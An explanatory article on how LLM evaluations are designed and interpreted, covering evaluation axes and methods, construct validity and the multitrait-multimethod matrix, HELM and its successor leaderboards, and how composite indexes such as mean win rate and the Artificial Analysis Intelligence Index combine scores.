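# What LLM evaluations measure and how they measure it

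## What an evaluation measures and how it measures it

An evaluation of a large language model (LLM) is a procedure that turns the behaviour of a model, or of a product that contains one, into a result that people can compare with others, such as a percentage of correct answers, a place in a ranking or a price per task. Companies use evaluations to choose a model for a job, researchers use them to follow the progress of the field, and developers and governments use them to judge risk. Designing an evaluation involves choosing what to measure, such as skill at mathematics or willingness to help with a crime, and how to measure it, such as with an exam or a vote.

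Visitors to the website Arena (2026) put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the reply they prefer. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 ranked fifth there on 22 November 2026, with a rating of 1,507. Suppose that on the same day it also came first on an exam of 2,500 questions with an answer key. The exam counts correct answers to questions that specialists wrote in advance, while the vote counts how often visitors preferred a model's reply to a question of their own, such as a request for a recipe. Both results could be right, because a model can know more than its rivals and still write in a way that people enjoy less.

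A rank also depends on which other models are in the list. The same model ranked second in the week of 12 to 18 October, with the same rating of 1,507, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the weekly ranking. By late November, three models that had not been in October's top ten ranked above it. The October rating also had a margin of 8 points either way, and the ratings of the next four models down fell within that range.

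### Axes and methods

The *axis* of an evaluation is what the evaluator wants to measure. Five axes cover most current practice. Capability is what a model can do, such as answer law questions or write a working program. Preference is what people like in a model's responses. Safety is how far a model avoids causing or assisting harm, and the opposite failure is over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests. Efficiency is how much money, time or energy it takes to produce a result. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct.

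The *method* is everything about how the measurement happens. It has four parts: the task, the format in which the model must respond, the scorer, and the rule that turns the scored responses into a result. In MMLU, a well-known test with multiple-choice questions from professional exams, the task is an exam question, the format is a choice among options, the scorer is a program that compares the choice with an answer key, and the rule is a simple fraction:

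accuracy = number of correct answers ÷ number of questions

MMLU is a static benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with an answer key or an automatic check. HumanEval, a programming test, checks whether the code a model writes works. In Arena, people vote for the better of two responses without an answer key, and a statistical model called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. An LLM can also compare or grade responses, as GPT-4 does in MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations. Trials with people are slower and more expensive. An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a RAND Corporation trial that set aside up to 3,600 hours for teams to plan a biological attack. The trial found that the LLMs of the time were not significantly more useful to the teams than the internet. Other evaluations use logs and price lists to measure the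 resources a model used while it worked.

Red teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke a model into misbehaving, is better thought of as a way of finding tasks than as a separate method, though it is often called one. Someone or something still has to decide whether each reply was a failure.

One set of questions can measure both capability and calibration. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions with closed answers. Checking the models' answers against the key measures capability, and comparing their confidence with their accuracy measures calibration. Scale AI reported that the leading models of that time had low accuracy and were systematically overconfident.

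### The grid

The grid pairs each axis with each method. The two most common combinations are in bold, and a dash marks a combination that is rare or makes little sense.

| Axis | Answer key or automatic check | Pairwise vote | LLM judge | Trial with people | Log or price list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | **MMLU, HumanEval** | Arena, read as a test of ability | grading a written solution | students solving security problems with a model's help | — |
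| Preference | — | **Arena, read as a record of taste** | MT-Bench | ratings after a period of real use | — |
| Safety | multiple-choice tests of social bias | choosing the less harmful of two replies | marking whether a reply refuses | RAND's attack-planning exercise | — |
| Efficiency | — | — | — | time people need with and without a model | price per million tokens |
| Calibration | Humanity's Last Exam, with stated confidence | — | — | — | — |

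Many capability evaluations are static benchmarks, for practical reasons. Once built, a static benchmark takes few people to run, and because its questions stay the same, results can be compared between models and over time. CSET notes that this is why developers usually feature benchmark scores most prominently when they release a model. There are comparatively few widely used benchmarks for ethics and safety.

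An older inventory, *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), shows the same pattern. It lists 46 popular benchmarks with the criterion that each one applies. Most of the criteria concern knowledge or skill in some field. Three entries mention a vote or a win rate, and in two of those the voter is a model. One entry mentions calibration, and none mentions money, time or energy.

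Pairwise comparison became common for tasks where an answer key is hard to write, such as writing a condolence letter, which has no single correct version. Arena presents its main list as showing which model is best at everyday chat, and by 22 November 2026 it had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 models. According to Chang and colleagues, PandaLM, a model trained to act as a judge, compares responses on qualities such as conciseness, clarity and formality. Exact scoring handles such matters of style and helpfulness badly.

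Efficiency tends to be reported in a separate column, though it can change how a reader interprets the other results. In the October ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output (a token is a word or a piece of one). MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, cost $0.44 and $0.87, and its rating was 27 points lower. The votes and prices don't establish whether 27 points are worth paying 23 times as much for output.

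### What 445 benchmarks measure, and with what

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) closely examines the fullest cell of the grid. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine specialists then read the 522 papers and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

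The reviewers analyzed every benchmark using the same four terms. The *phenomenon* is what the benchmark is meant to measure, the *task* stands in for it, the *metric* scores the task, and the *claim* is what researchers then conclude about the phenomenon. Their example is GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics word problems. The phenomenon is mathematical reasoning in several steps, the task is to write short answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the one in the key. A claim might be that one model reasons better than another.

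A construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability or harmlessness, so evaluators have to infer it from scores. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the scores justify that inference. Price is not a construct in this sense because it appears on an invoice, though people can still disagree about which costs to include.

Exact matching was the most common scoring method in the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed: 81.3% used it at least in part, and 40.7% used nothing else. LLM judges were used in 17.1% of the benchmarks and were the only method in 3.1%. Human ratings were used in 13.0% and were the only method in 1.8%. Multiple choice was a response format in 40.0%, and fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but Bean and colleagues judged 47.8%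 of those definitions to be contested. Only about half of all the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so most give readers no way to check whether a difference in scores is due to chance. Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample from all those that could have been in the test. The standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. A two-point lead over another model could easily be due to chance.

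Much of the advice in the review concerns abilities that affect a benchmark's score even though the benchmark isn't meant to measure them. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 61.2% tested a phenomenon made up of several sub-abilities, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each one separately. Structured output such as JSON, a strict notation for data, was required by 21.1% of the benchmarks and can be hard for a model in itself. A model that solves the problem but misplaces a bracket gets the same zero as a model that cannot solve it. The reviewers suggest testing the formatting skill separately, allowing retries, and, where an LLM extracts the answer from a longer reply, checking the extractor for errors.

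GSM8K holds up fairly well. Its creators wrote the problems from scratch and said what the test was for. They also noted that the difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and that arithmetic mistakes could distort the results, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would also estimate how much reading and how much logic each problem demands, and would let models answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates, so that no score depends on access to a calculator. They point out that performance drops markedly on new problems of the same kind, and the likely cause is contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. They accept GSM8K as a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, but find it unclear whether it measures logical reasoning more broadly.

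These percentages describe one region of the grid. The reviewers admitted papers about the capabilities of LLMs and excluded those solely about technical matters such as speed or energy use. The sample includes some safety benchmarks (8.1% of it concerned alignment, the fit between a model's behaviour and human intentions or values), but a voting website or a price comparison was unlikely to be included. The low share of human ratings therefore describes benchmark papers and does not measure how often people vote on chatbots. The sample also misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Some of the coding took judgement. When a second person coded 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. I would not rely on the exact share of "contested" definitions, but a paper's use of exact matching is easier to establish.

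### An older distinction

Psychologists studied this problem long before language models existed. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske (1959), who studied tests of personality and ability, argued that every test is a "trait-method unit". They meant that a score always reflects both the trait the tester wants to measure and features of the procedure that could also appear in a test of something else. For example, a teacher who likes a pupil may rate everything about the pupil highly. Campbell and Fiske cite an early example in which ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, far higher than seemed reasonable.

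The first surveys of LLM evaluation made a similar distinction, though more to classify evaluations than to diagnose problems with them. Chang and colleagues divided the field into what, where and how to evaluate. "What" meant the kind of task, from translation to medical questions, "where" meant the dataset or benchmark, and "how" meant automatic or human evaluation, depending on whether a computer can calculate the criterion. The division between automatic and human evaluation is coarse. The survey lists Chatbot Arena (now Arena) among the benchmarks with automatic evaluation, although people cast every vote, and it also counts LLM judges as automatic. Separating the scorer from the rule that combines the scores removes the difficulty, because in Arena people do the scoring and a formula combines their votes.

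The five axes above are one convenient division among several. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2023) uses three groups: knowledge and capability, alignment, and safety. *LLMEval* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) criticizes earlier research for dealing mostly with what and where to evaluate and neglecting how. It compares scoring by on-site staff, crowd workers, members of the public and GPT-4, under several scoring schemes and ranking systems. The study collected 243,337 human annotations from 2,186 people, along with 57,511 automatic results.

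Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a fuller account of how an idea becomes a number, which they borrow from political science. They distinguish four levels. The top level is the *background concept*, which covers all the meanings that people attach to a word. The second is the *systematized concept*, one explicit definition tied to things that people can observe. The third consists of the *measurement instruments*, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules, and the fourth consists of the *measurements* themselves.

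Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every idea of what demeaning means. To systematize it, an evaluator picks certain groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and searches the research literature for linguistic patterns that mark such text, such as likening a group to an animal or a disease. The number of times each pattern occurs in an output is an indicator, and the sum of the indicators is the amount of demeaning text. The evaluator then builds the instruments by deciding who will count the patterns, writing their instructions and running a pilot. Applying the instruments to a sample of outputs produces the measurements. In the last step, interrogation, the result is checked, and the evaluator may need to return to any earlier level. For instance, a colleague might notice that the patterns omit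 common slurs, which is a fault in the definition that more careful counting would not fix.

Wallach and colleagues think that people in machine learning often jump from the top level to the third. Mathematical reasoning is one of their examples. MATH is presented as a test of problem-solving ability, and FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark, as a test of what AI might contribute to mathematical research. Both concepts are called mathematical reasoning, but they are different, and neither is fully defined before it is turned into a set of problems. So when two such tests give conflicting results for a model, it is hard to tell whether they measure different concepts or one of them is faulty.

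The authors concede that adopting the proposal would take a lot of work, but they answer that careful evaluators already think about their assumptions and would only have to write them down. That is plausible. Their position paper argues that the four levels would expose more flaws, but it does not test whether evaluations built this way predict a model's behavior in use better than ordinary ones do.

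### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Two of the checks that Wallach and colleagues list go back to Campbell and Fiske. Tests have *convergent validity* if those of the same construct agree even when their methods differ, and *discriminant validity* if those of different constructs agree less. Campbell and Fiske saw that examining both requires measuring at least two traits, or constructs, with at least two methods each, and tabulating the correlations between all the combinations. This table is called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

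A small example has two constructs, reasoning and the refusal of harmful requests, and two methods, multiple choice and an LLM judge. That makes four tests:

- reasoning by multiple choice: the model picks the solution to a puzzle from four options
- reasoning by judge: the model writes out a solution and an LLM grades it
- refusal by multiple choice: the model picks, from four replies to a harmful request, the one it would give
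- refusal by judge: the model replies freely and an LLM grades how clearly it refused

Thirty models take all four tests. Each pair of tests has a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is high if the models that do well on one test also do well on the other. The table shows invented correlations for two imaginary outcomes.

| Pair of tests | What the pair shares | Outcome A (invented) | Outcome B (invented) |
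|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning by multiple choice, reasoning by judge | construct | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Refusal by multiple choice, refusal by judge | construct | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Reasoning by multiple choice, refusal by multiple choice | method | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning by judge, refusal by judge | method | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Reasoning by multiple choice, refusal by judge | neither | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning by judge, refusal by multiple choice | neither | 0.20 | 0.15 |

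Campbell and Fiske's first three requirements concern pairs of tests that share a construct. Their correlations should be clearly above zero, higher than those of pairs that share nothing, and higher than those of pairs that share only a method. Outcome A meets all three. Outcome B narrowly meets the second but fails the third by a wide margin, because two multiple-choice tests of different constructs correlate at 0.75 and two tests of reasoning at only 0.30. The excess is a *method effect*, the part of a score or a correlation that comes from the method and not from the construct. It may arise here because some models are simply good at picking options. A fourth requirement, that the constructs relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, can be checked only with at least three constructs.

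A researcher in outcome B who ran only the two multiple-choice tests would find a correlation of 0.75. If she then announced that models which reason well are also safer, she could not tell from her data that there was a problem with this conclusion.

Campbell and Fiske found that real matrices looked more like outcome B than most psychologists would have expected. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test.

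In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) raise two familiar statistical objections to Campbell and Fiske's 1959 rules. The rules use raw correlations, which random error in the tests distorts, and they include no formal test of whether one correlation is really larger than another. Marsh, Guo and colleagues propose measuring each combination of trait and method with several items and estimating the correlations after correcting for error. Another problem is that the methods may not be independent. Campbell and Fiske wanted methods as different from each other as possible, and if two methods overlap, all the correlations between them rise. They thought that perhaps the most a tester could hope for was relative validity, meaning agreement on a trait beyond what the methods share.

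With language models there is an extra complication, since the test-takers differ so much in size. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, cite work by Kearns in which simple statistical models of benchmark scores mostly tracked how large the LLMs were. If big models beat small ones at everything, tests of unrelated abilities will correlate whatever their format. Sakhawat and colleagues propose a version of the matrix for LLMs, in which an observed difference between outputs is the sum of three parts:

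observed difference = trait + method + random error

Here the "method" is a change in how the evaluator words the question, such as a paraphrase or a translation. If a model's answers shift under translation but not under paraphrase, the problem is with that one method. If they shift under every change, the model itself is unstable. The scheme applies only to text whose meaning changes gradually. It excludes formal logic, arithmetic and program code, where one wrong character can reverse the result, and therefore much of what static benchmarks test.

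### Preference as a construct and as a method

The grid has a flaw in its vocabulary that more data cannot fix. "Preference" is the name of an axis (what people like) and also the usual name for a method (asking people which of two things they like). CSET presents Chatbot Arena as a way to assess general capabilities through votes, while IT之家 says the ranking reflects users' subjective preference and is not an absolute test of ability. Both describe the same kind of votes, but they differ on what the votes measure.

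Campbell and Fiske noticed that whether something counts as a trait or a method depends on what the tester wants to measure. For example, some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. Most testers consider this a nuisance, but a psychologist who studies acquiescence wants to measure it. Marsh and colleagues go further and treat traits and methods as two equal dimensions of a study, either of which may be of interest.

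The same holds for a confident tone that wins votes. A company choosing a chatbot for casual conversation wants the ranking to reflect the tone's appeal, but for a hospital that reads the ranking as a guide to medical accuracy, that appeal is a method effect, and possibly a dangerous one. It helps to call the construct *preference* and the method a pairwise vote, though this does not separate the two in the data. Separating them requires a second measure of what people like, such as which model they return to after working with it for a month, and a check of whether the two rankings agree.

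## HELM: scoring every model on seven metrics

Most benchmarks fill a single cell of the grid, but Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) tried to fill a large part of it at once with HELM, described in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). Liang, Bommasani and colleagues tested 30 models on 16 core scenarios and aimed to compute seven metrics on each. A scenario is a task in a particular domain and language, such as answering questions about stories in English. All 16 were in English and covered six tasks, including summarizing news and detecting toxic comments.

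One reason for HELM was that published results for different models covered few of the same datasets. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues found that the average model previously had results on only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios. The original papers for two major models, T5 and Anthropic-LM, had no dataset in common. HELM raised the average to 96.0% and gave every model the same prompts, normally with five solved examples before the question. This took about 12 billion tokens, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and some 19,500 hours of GPU time for open ones.

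The researchers also objected to the habit of measuring accuracy on one dataset and toxicity on another. They wanted to measure all the metrics on the same tasks, so that trade-offs would be visible and the other metrics would not become "second-class citizens to accuracy".

### The metrics and the empty cells

To choose the metrics, the team collected the qualities that AI conferences list in their calls for papers. They kept those that an outsider can measure by querying a model, without knowing how its developer built it or where people will use it.

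| Metric | What HELM computed |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | exact matches, word overlap with a reference answer, or a similar score, depending on the task |
| Calibration | the gap between the probability a model gave its answers and how often they were right |
| Robustness | accuracy on the worst version of each question after small edits such as typos |
| Fairness | the same, after edits such as a change of dialect or of the gender of the people mentioned |
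| Bias | how unevenly a model's own text mentions social groups or links them to stereotyped terms |
| Toxicity | the share of a model's texts that Perspective API, an automatic classifier, marks as toxic |
| Efficiency | running time, and the energy and carbon cost of training |

Accuracy belongs to the capability axis, and bias and toxicity belong to safety. Calibration and efficiency each have their own axis. Robustness and fairness are harder to place because both measure accuracy again on altered questions. None of the seven metrics covers preference, as the team left out "user experience" because measuring it requires knowledge of the social context.

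HELM measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of its 16 scenarios and seven metrics (87.5%). Eight of the 14 gaps are bias and toxicity on four multiple-choice sets, where the model picks an option and writes no text that could be biased or toxic. The other six are calibration, robustness and fairness on the two summarization sets. HELM tests robustness and fairness by altering the input, and the researchers doubted this would give a valid measurement for summarization, since it is hard to say how the ideal summary should change when the article does. A model can still summarize news unfairly, but HELM had no reliable way to score that.

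### How the metrics moved with accuracy

HELM found opposite relationships between accuracy and calibration on two multiple-choice tests of common sense, so an evaluator who used only one would have reached a conclusion that the other contradicts. On OpenBookQA, which asks about elementary science facts, the more accurate models were also better calibrated, with a correlation above 0.8. On HellaSwag, which asks which ending best continues a short text, the more accurate models were worse calibrated, with a correlation above 0.85 between accuracy and calibration error. The two most accurate models on HellaSwag had calibration errors of 0.286 and 0.341, which means that their confidence differed from their actual accuracy by about 29 and 34 percentage points on average.

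Liang, Bommasani and colleagues found that the way the evaluator puts the question to the model also affects the relationship, and has large effects on accuracy too. Meta's model OPT scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when the evaluators scored each ending in a separate prompt, and 30.2%, close to guessing, when all the endings appeared together as in an exam. On OpenBookQA, OPT and Anthropic-LM were nearly level (58.6% and 55.8%) when the evaluators scored each option separately and corrected for how probable its wording was without the question. In the exam format, OPT fell to 30.9% and Anthropic-LM rose to 69.6%. This is a method effect in Campbell and Fiske's sense. Giving every model the same prompt doesn't remove it, because the prompt may suit one model better than another.

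Robustness and fairness correlated very strongly with accuracy in every scenario. The researchers attribute this partly to their choice of measures, which is reasonable because all three metrics score the same questions against the same answer key. The correlation hides some large drops in score. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, was the third most accurate on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, with 72.6%, but its score fell to 38.9% after small edits such as typos.

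HELM's fairness metric measures how well a model answers when the question changes, while its bias metric measures whom the model mentions in its own text. Models with better fairness scores tended to show *more* gender bias, with an average correlation above 0.5. Bias and toxicity scores also diverged in some scenarios. T0++ was the most toxic model in head-to-head comparisons but among the three least gender-biased.

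The correlations between toxicity and the other metrics were near zero on average. This is weak evidence about whether accurate models are safer, because nearly all the toxicity rates were close to zero, and a metric that hardly varies cannot correlate strongly with much. Across all 30 models, there was no strong trade-off between accuracy and efficiency, although within each family the larger models were more accurate and took more compute to run.

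These correlations describe the models of 2022, few of which were trained to follow instructions, and may not hold today. The reversal between OpenBookQA and HellaSwag also shows that the relation between two metrics can depend on the dataset, even for the same models.

### What the later leaderboards kept

A year later CRFM released a smaller successor. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, called the original comprehensive but "quite heavyweight", and restricted the new benchmark to capabilities. They added medicine, law and translation, and made several cuts:

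- Robustness and fairness went because the original metrics had correlated so well with accuracy.
- Calibration went because many newer models no longer revealed the probabilities behind their answers.
- Safety was to get its own benchmark, developed with the industry consortium MLCommons.

The first cut makes sense for ranking models, since a metric that nearly repeats the accuracy ranking adds little. It makes less sense for someone choosing one model, who would want to know about a drop like TNLG's. Removing calibration lost information that nothing else on the board supplied, because accuracy had been a poor guide to it. The obstacle was access to the models' probabilities, which an evaluator can partly get around by asking the model to state its confidence, as Scale AI does for Humanity's Last Exam. The stated confidence may differ from the hidden probability, but it is what a user sees.

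The safety leaderboard, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), followed in November 2024. It combined five benchmarks covering six kinds of risk, such as fraud, violence and harassment, and tested 24 models. One of the benchmarks is a set of 100 blunt requests that touch on severe harms. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* lists 81 models' results on this set, taken from a later version of the HELM leaderboard, and marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones.

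A separate safety leaderboard departs from HELM's 2022 principle of measuring capability and safety on the same tasks. Readers can look up both results for a model, but they can't see how much a gain in one reduces the other on the same task. There is still a good argument for separate safety tests, which can be built to provoke failures and so are more likely to find them. In the original study, ordinary tasks provoked almost no toxic text, while prompts that were already toxic provoked much more.

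The main leaderboard changed again in March 2025. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) uses one dataset for each of five abilities: general knowledge, reasoning, following instructions, dialogue and mathematics. Two of the five datasets are multiple choice. A program checks the instruction-following test, and three LLM judges score the dialogue and mathematics answers. HELM's software can still compute efficiency, bias and toxicity, according to Stanford CRFM's guide to it, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. The guide now refers readers to a maintenance mode policy.

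### Mean win rate

In 2022 the HELM team declined to combine its results into one number. They did not believe that any single formula could satisfy everyone's preferences, though they conceded that such numbers are useful, as GDP and calories are. They did publish how often each model beat the others on each metric, and HELM Lite turned this idea into its overall ranking. The *mean win rate* is the share of the other models that a model beats in a scenario, averaged over the scenarios:

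mean win rate = average over scenarios of (number of models beaten ÷ number of other models)

Mean win rate uses only the order of the models on each scenario, so it can combine scenarios scored by metrics with different units, such as exact match and word overlap.

The weakness is easiest to see with invented scores. Models A and B take three tests, and later C and D take them too.

| | A | B | C | D |
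|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 80 | 79 | 60 | 50 |
| Scenario 2 | 70 | 69 | 55 | 45 |
| Scenario 3 | 40 | 75 | 60 | 50 |
| Mean win rate, A and B only | 0.67 | 0.33 | | |
| Mean win rate, all four | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Mean score | 63.3 | 74.3 | 58.3 | 48.3 |

With only two models in the table, A wins two of the three scenarios, so its mean win rate is 0.67 and B's is 0.33. When C and D are added, A beats all three rivals in each of the first two scenarios and none in the third, so its mean win rate is (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3, still 0.67. B beats two of its three rivals in each of the first two scenarios and all three in the third, so its mean win rate rises to (⅔ + ⅔ + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.78. B now leads, although neither model's scores on the scenarios have changed.

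The example also shows that the win rate ignores the size of each margin. A wins two scenarios by one point each and loses another by 35 points, but it still ranks above B when only those two models are compared. If a rerun moved scenario 1 by two points in B's favour, B would rank above A.

Xu and colleagues said they replaced the mean win rate with the mean score because the win rate depends on the other models and is sensitive to small differences. But the mean score, unlike the win rate, averages different metrics, which Liang, Mai and colleagues had already called "dubious semantically". In HELM Capabilities, accuracy runs from 0 to 1, but the judges mark dialogue from 1 to 10, so the team rescales the dialogue marks to run from 0 to 1. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet second with 0.674. A quarter of a mark in dialogue changes the overall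 score by 0.25 ÷ 9 ÷ 5, or about 0.0056, which is more than Gemini's lead of 0.005. Gemini led mainly because of its mathematics score, and other models were best on the remaining four tests.

### Two current composites

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, avoids the plain average. It fits a statistical model to results from many benchmarks and estimates an ability for each LLM along with a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark:

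expected score = S(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Here S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model that scores 60% on a hard benchmark can therefore receive a higher ability estimate than one that scores 80% on an easy benchmark. Two models can be compared even if they were run on different benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks. This method relies on the strong assumption that one underlying ability explains performance on all the benchmarks. A later section covers the evidence for this assumption.

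Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, chooses its weights by hand. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, current in late November 2026, gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests:

| Test | Weight | How Artificial Analysis scores it |
|---|---|---|
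| AA-Briefcase (business projects) | 15% | rating from LLM-judged comparisons and a checklist |
| AutomationBench-AA (office software) | 5% | share of objectives met, zero after a forbidden action |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | LLM-graded checklist, every item must pass |
| FrontierCode (changes to software) | 15% | automatic tests and an LLM judge |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 10% | automatic tests |
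| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | automatic tests |
| CritPt (hard science problems) | 10% | automatic grading |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 15% | accuracy 10%, absence of hallucination 5% |
| HLE-Diamond (exam questions) | 10% | an LLM compares the answer with the key |

The index mostly measures capability, but it also covers parts of other axes. AutomationBench-AA adds a safety requirement by giving a model no credit for a task if it breaks a rule while completing it. AA-Briefcase includes judgements of which document looks more professional, which is close to measuring preference, but with LLMs as judges instead of people.

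AA-Omniscience rewards knowledge and penalizes wrong answers. It contributes up to 10 points to the index for accuracy and up to 5 for avoiding hallucination. A model with 50% accuracy and an 80% hallucination rate receives 5 + 1 = 6 points, and one with 40% accuracy and a 60% hallucination rate receives 4 + 2 = 6. Their scores match even though the first model answers more questions correctly, which makes it a better fit for tutoring quiz contestants, and the second hallucinates less often, which makes it a better fit for a medical advice line.

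The weights also determine how much a gain on one measure counts relative to a gain on another. Artificial Analysis converts an AA-Briefcase rating to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so 100 rating points add 0.05 to that score, or 0.75 points to the index. A model would need 7.5 percentage points more factual accuracy to gain the same amount. The company publishes the figures needed for this comparison, but few people who read a headline score of 50 or 60 will work it out.

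The design improves on the mean win rate in one respect, because models added later cannot change an earlier model's score. A rating based on comparisons depends on the opponents, so Artificial Analysis freezes each model's AA-Briefcase rating when the model joins the index.

### Is one number worth having?

Averaging reduces noise. If five tests each have the standard error of 1.8 points calculated earlier for a 500-question exam, and their errors are independent, the mean of the five has a standard error of 1.8 ÷ √5, or about 0.8 points. A composite can therefore show smaller differences than any of its parts, but its standard error is still larger than the half-point gap between Gemini and Claude in HELM Capabilities. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the tests share, such as those caused by a prompt format that suits one model.

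Index scores can be compared over time only while the components of the index stay the same, and developers' progress keeps forcing changes. When Artificial Analysis replaced three older tests in version 4.0 of its index, the best score fell from 73 to 50, as The Decoder reported, though no model had become worse. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Opus 5 first with 63 in August, after an update that changed the grading and slightly raised most scores. Version 5 has since replaced that version. A chart that joined the published scores would mix the models' progress with revisions to the test. The Epoch index handles such changes better because it places new benchmarks on the same scale as the old ones, but each addition can also shift the earlier estimates a little.

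The stronger objection is to the weights. Nobody can defend 15% for business projects and 5% for long documents as correct for every user, and if two models have different strengths, the weights decide which one leads. The choice matters less if models that do well on one test do well on all of them. Artificial Analysis partly answers the objection with separate indexes for professions such as law and finance. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* bases their weights on how often each ability appears in the field's real tasks. The finance index, for instance, gives 30% to carrying out multi-step office work and 25% to business knowledge. People in finance can dispute these weights because they are claims about what the job involves rather than general opinions about importance.

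A composite seems most useful for following the field or drawing up a shortlist. For the final choice, a buyer is better off with the separate scores and with the price, which neither index includes in its headline number. A composite also becomes a target for developers. Lambert (2026) observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field knows much more about raising scores than about creating meaningful benchmarks for the most advanced models.

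### Reporting the method with the score

Comparing or combining scores requires knowing how each one was produced. In its launch material for Gemini Ultra, Google compared the model's 90.04% on MMLU with a score for OpenAI's GPT-4. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) points out that Google used a more elaborate prompting technique for its own model. With the ordinary five examples that GPT-4 received, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%.

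Smaller details also affect scores. The official prompt for GPQA, the reasoning test in HELM Capabilities, asks models to finish with "The correct answer is" and their choice. Some models put the letter in bold or added the text of the option, and the official program for extracting answers missed these replies until Xu and colleagues changed it. In the mathematics test, the official instructions led the LLM judges to misread long wrong answers, so the team replaced the instructions.

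HELM publishes every prompt and response so that readers can see what a model wrote and why it lost the point. A published score needs to come with at least the exact model version, the prompt, the number of examples, the scorer, and the rule for combining results.

Without these details a score can be almost impossible to interpret. Xu and colleagues found four results for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU: 51.4% on one public leaderboard, 55.3% in HELM, 58.1% from the developer and 71.6% on the benchmark's own leaderboard. HELM had tested a compressed version of the model. It had also borrowed its prompt from GPQA, because MMLU-Pro had no official prompt for the way HELM asked the questions.

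## Fifty-six benchmarks compared: does the concept or the scoring format set the ranking?

Changes in procedure moved Qwen2.5's score on MMLU-Pro by as much as 20 points. If every model's score moved by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They asked whether two benchmarks rank models more similarly when they test the same concept or when they score answers in the same way.

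Seventeen of the benchmarks test capabilities, and 39 test some part of safety. The models come from 31 families, and the open ones range in size from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Campbell and Fiske's matrix requires every concept to be tested with every method. Existing benchmarks don't cover every combination, so the researchers used the combinations they could find.

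### From labels to correlations

Benchmark papers describe their aims in different words, so Desai and colleagues first grouped the benchmarks. They took a short phrase from each paper and put similar phrases under one label, using HELM's categories where they existed. This gave four capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and seven safety labels (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias).

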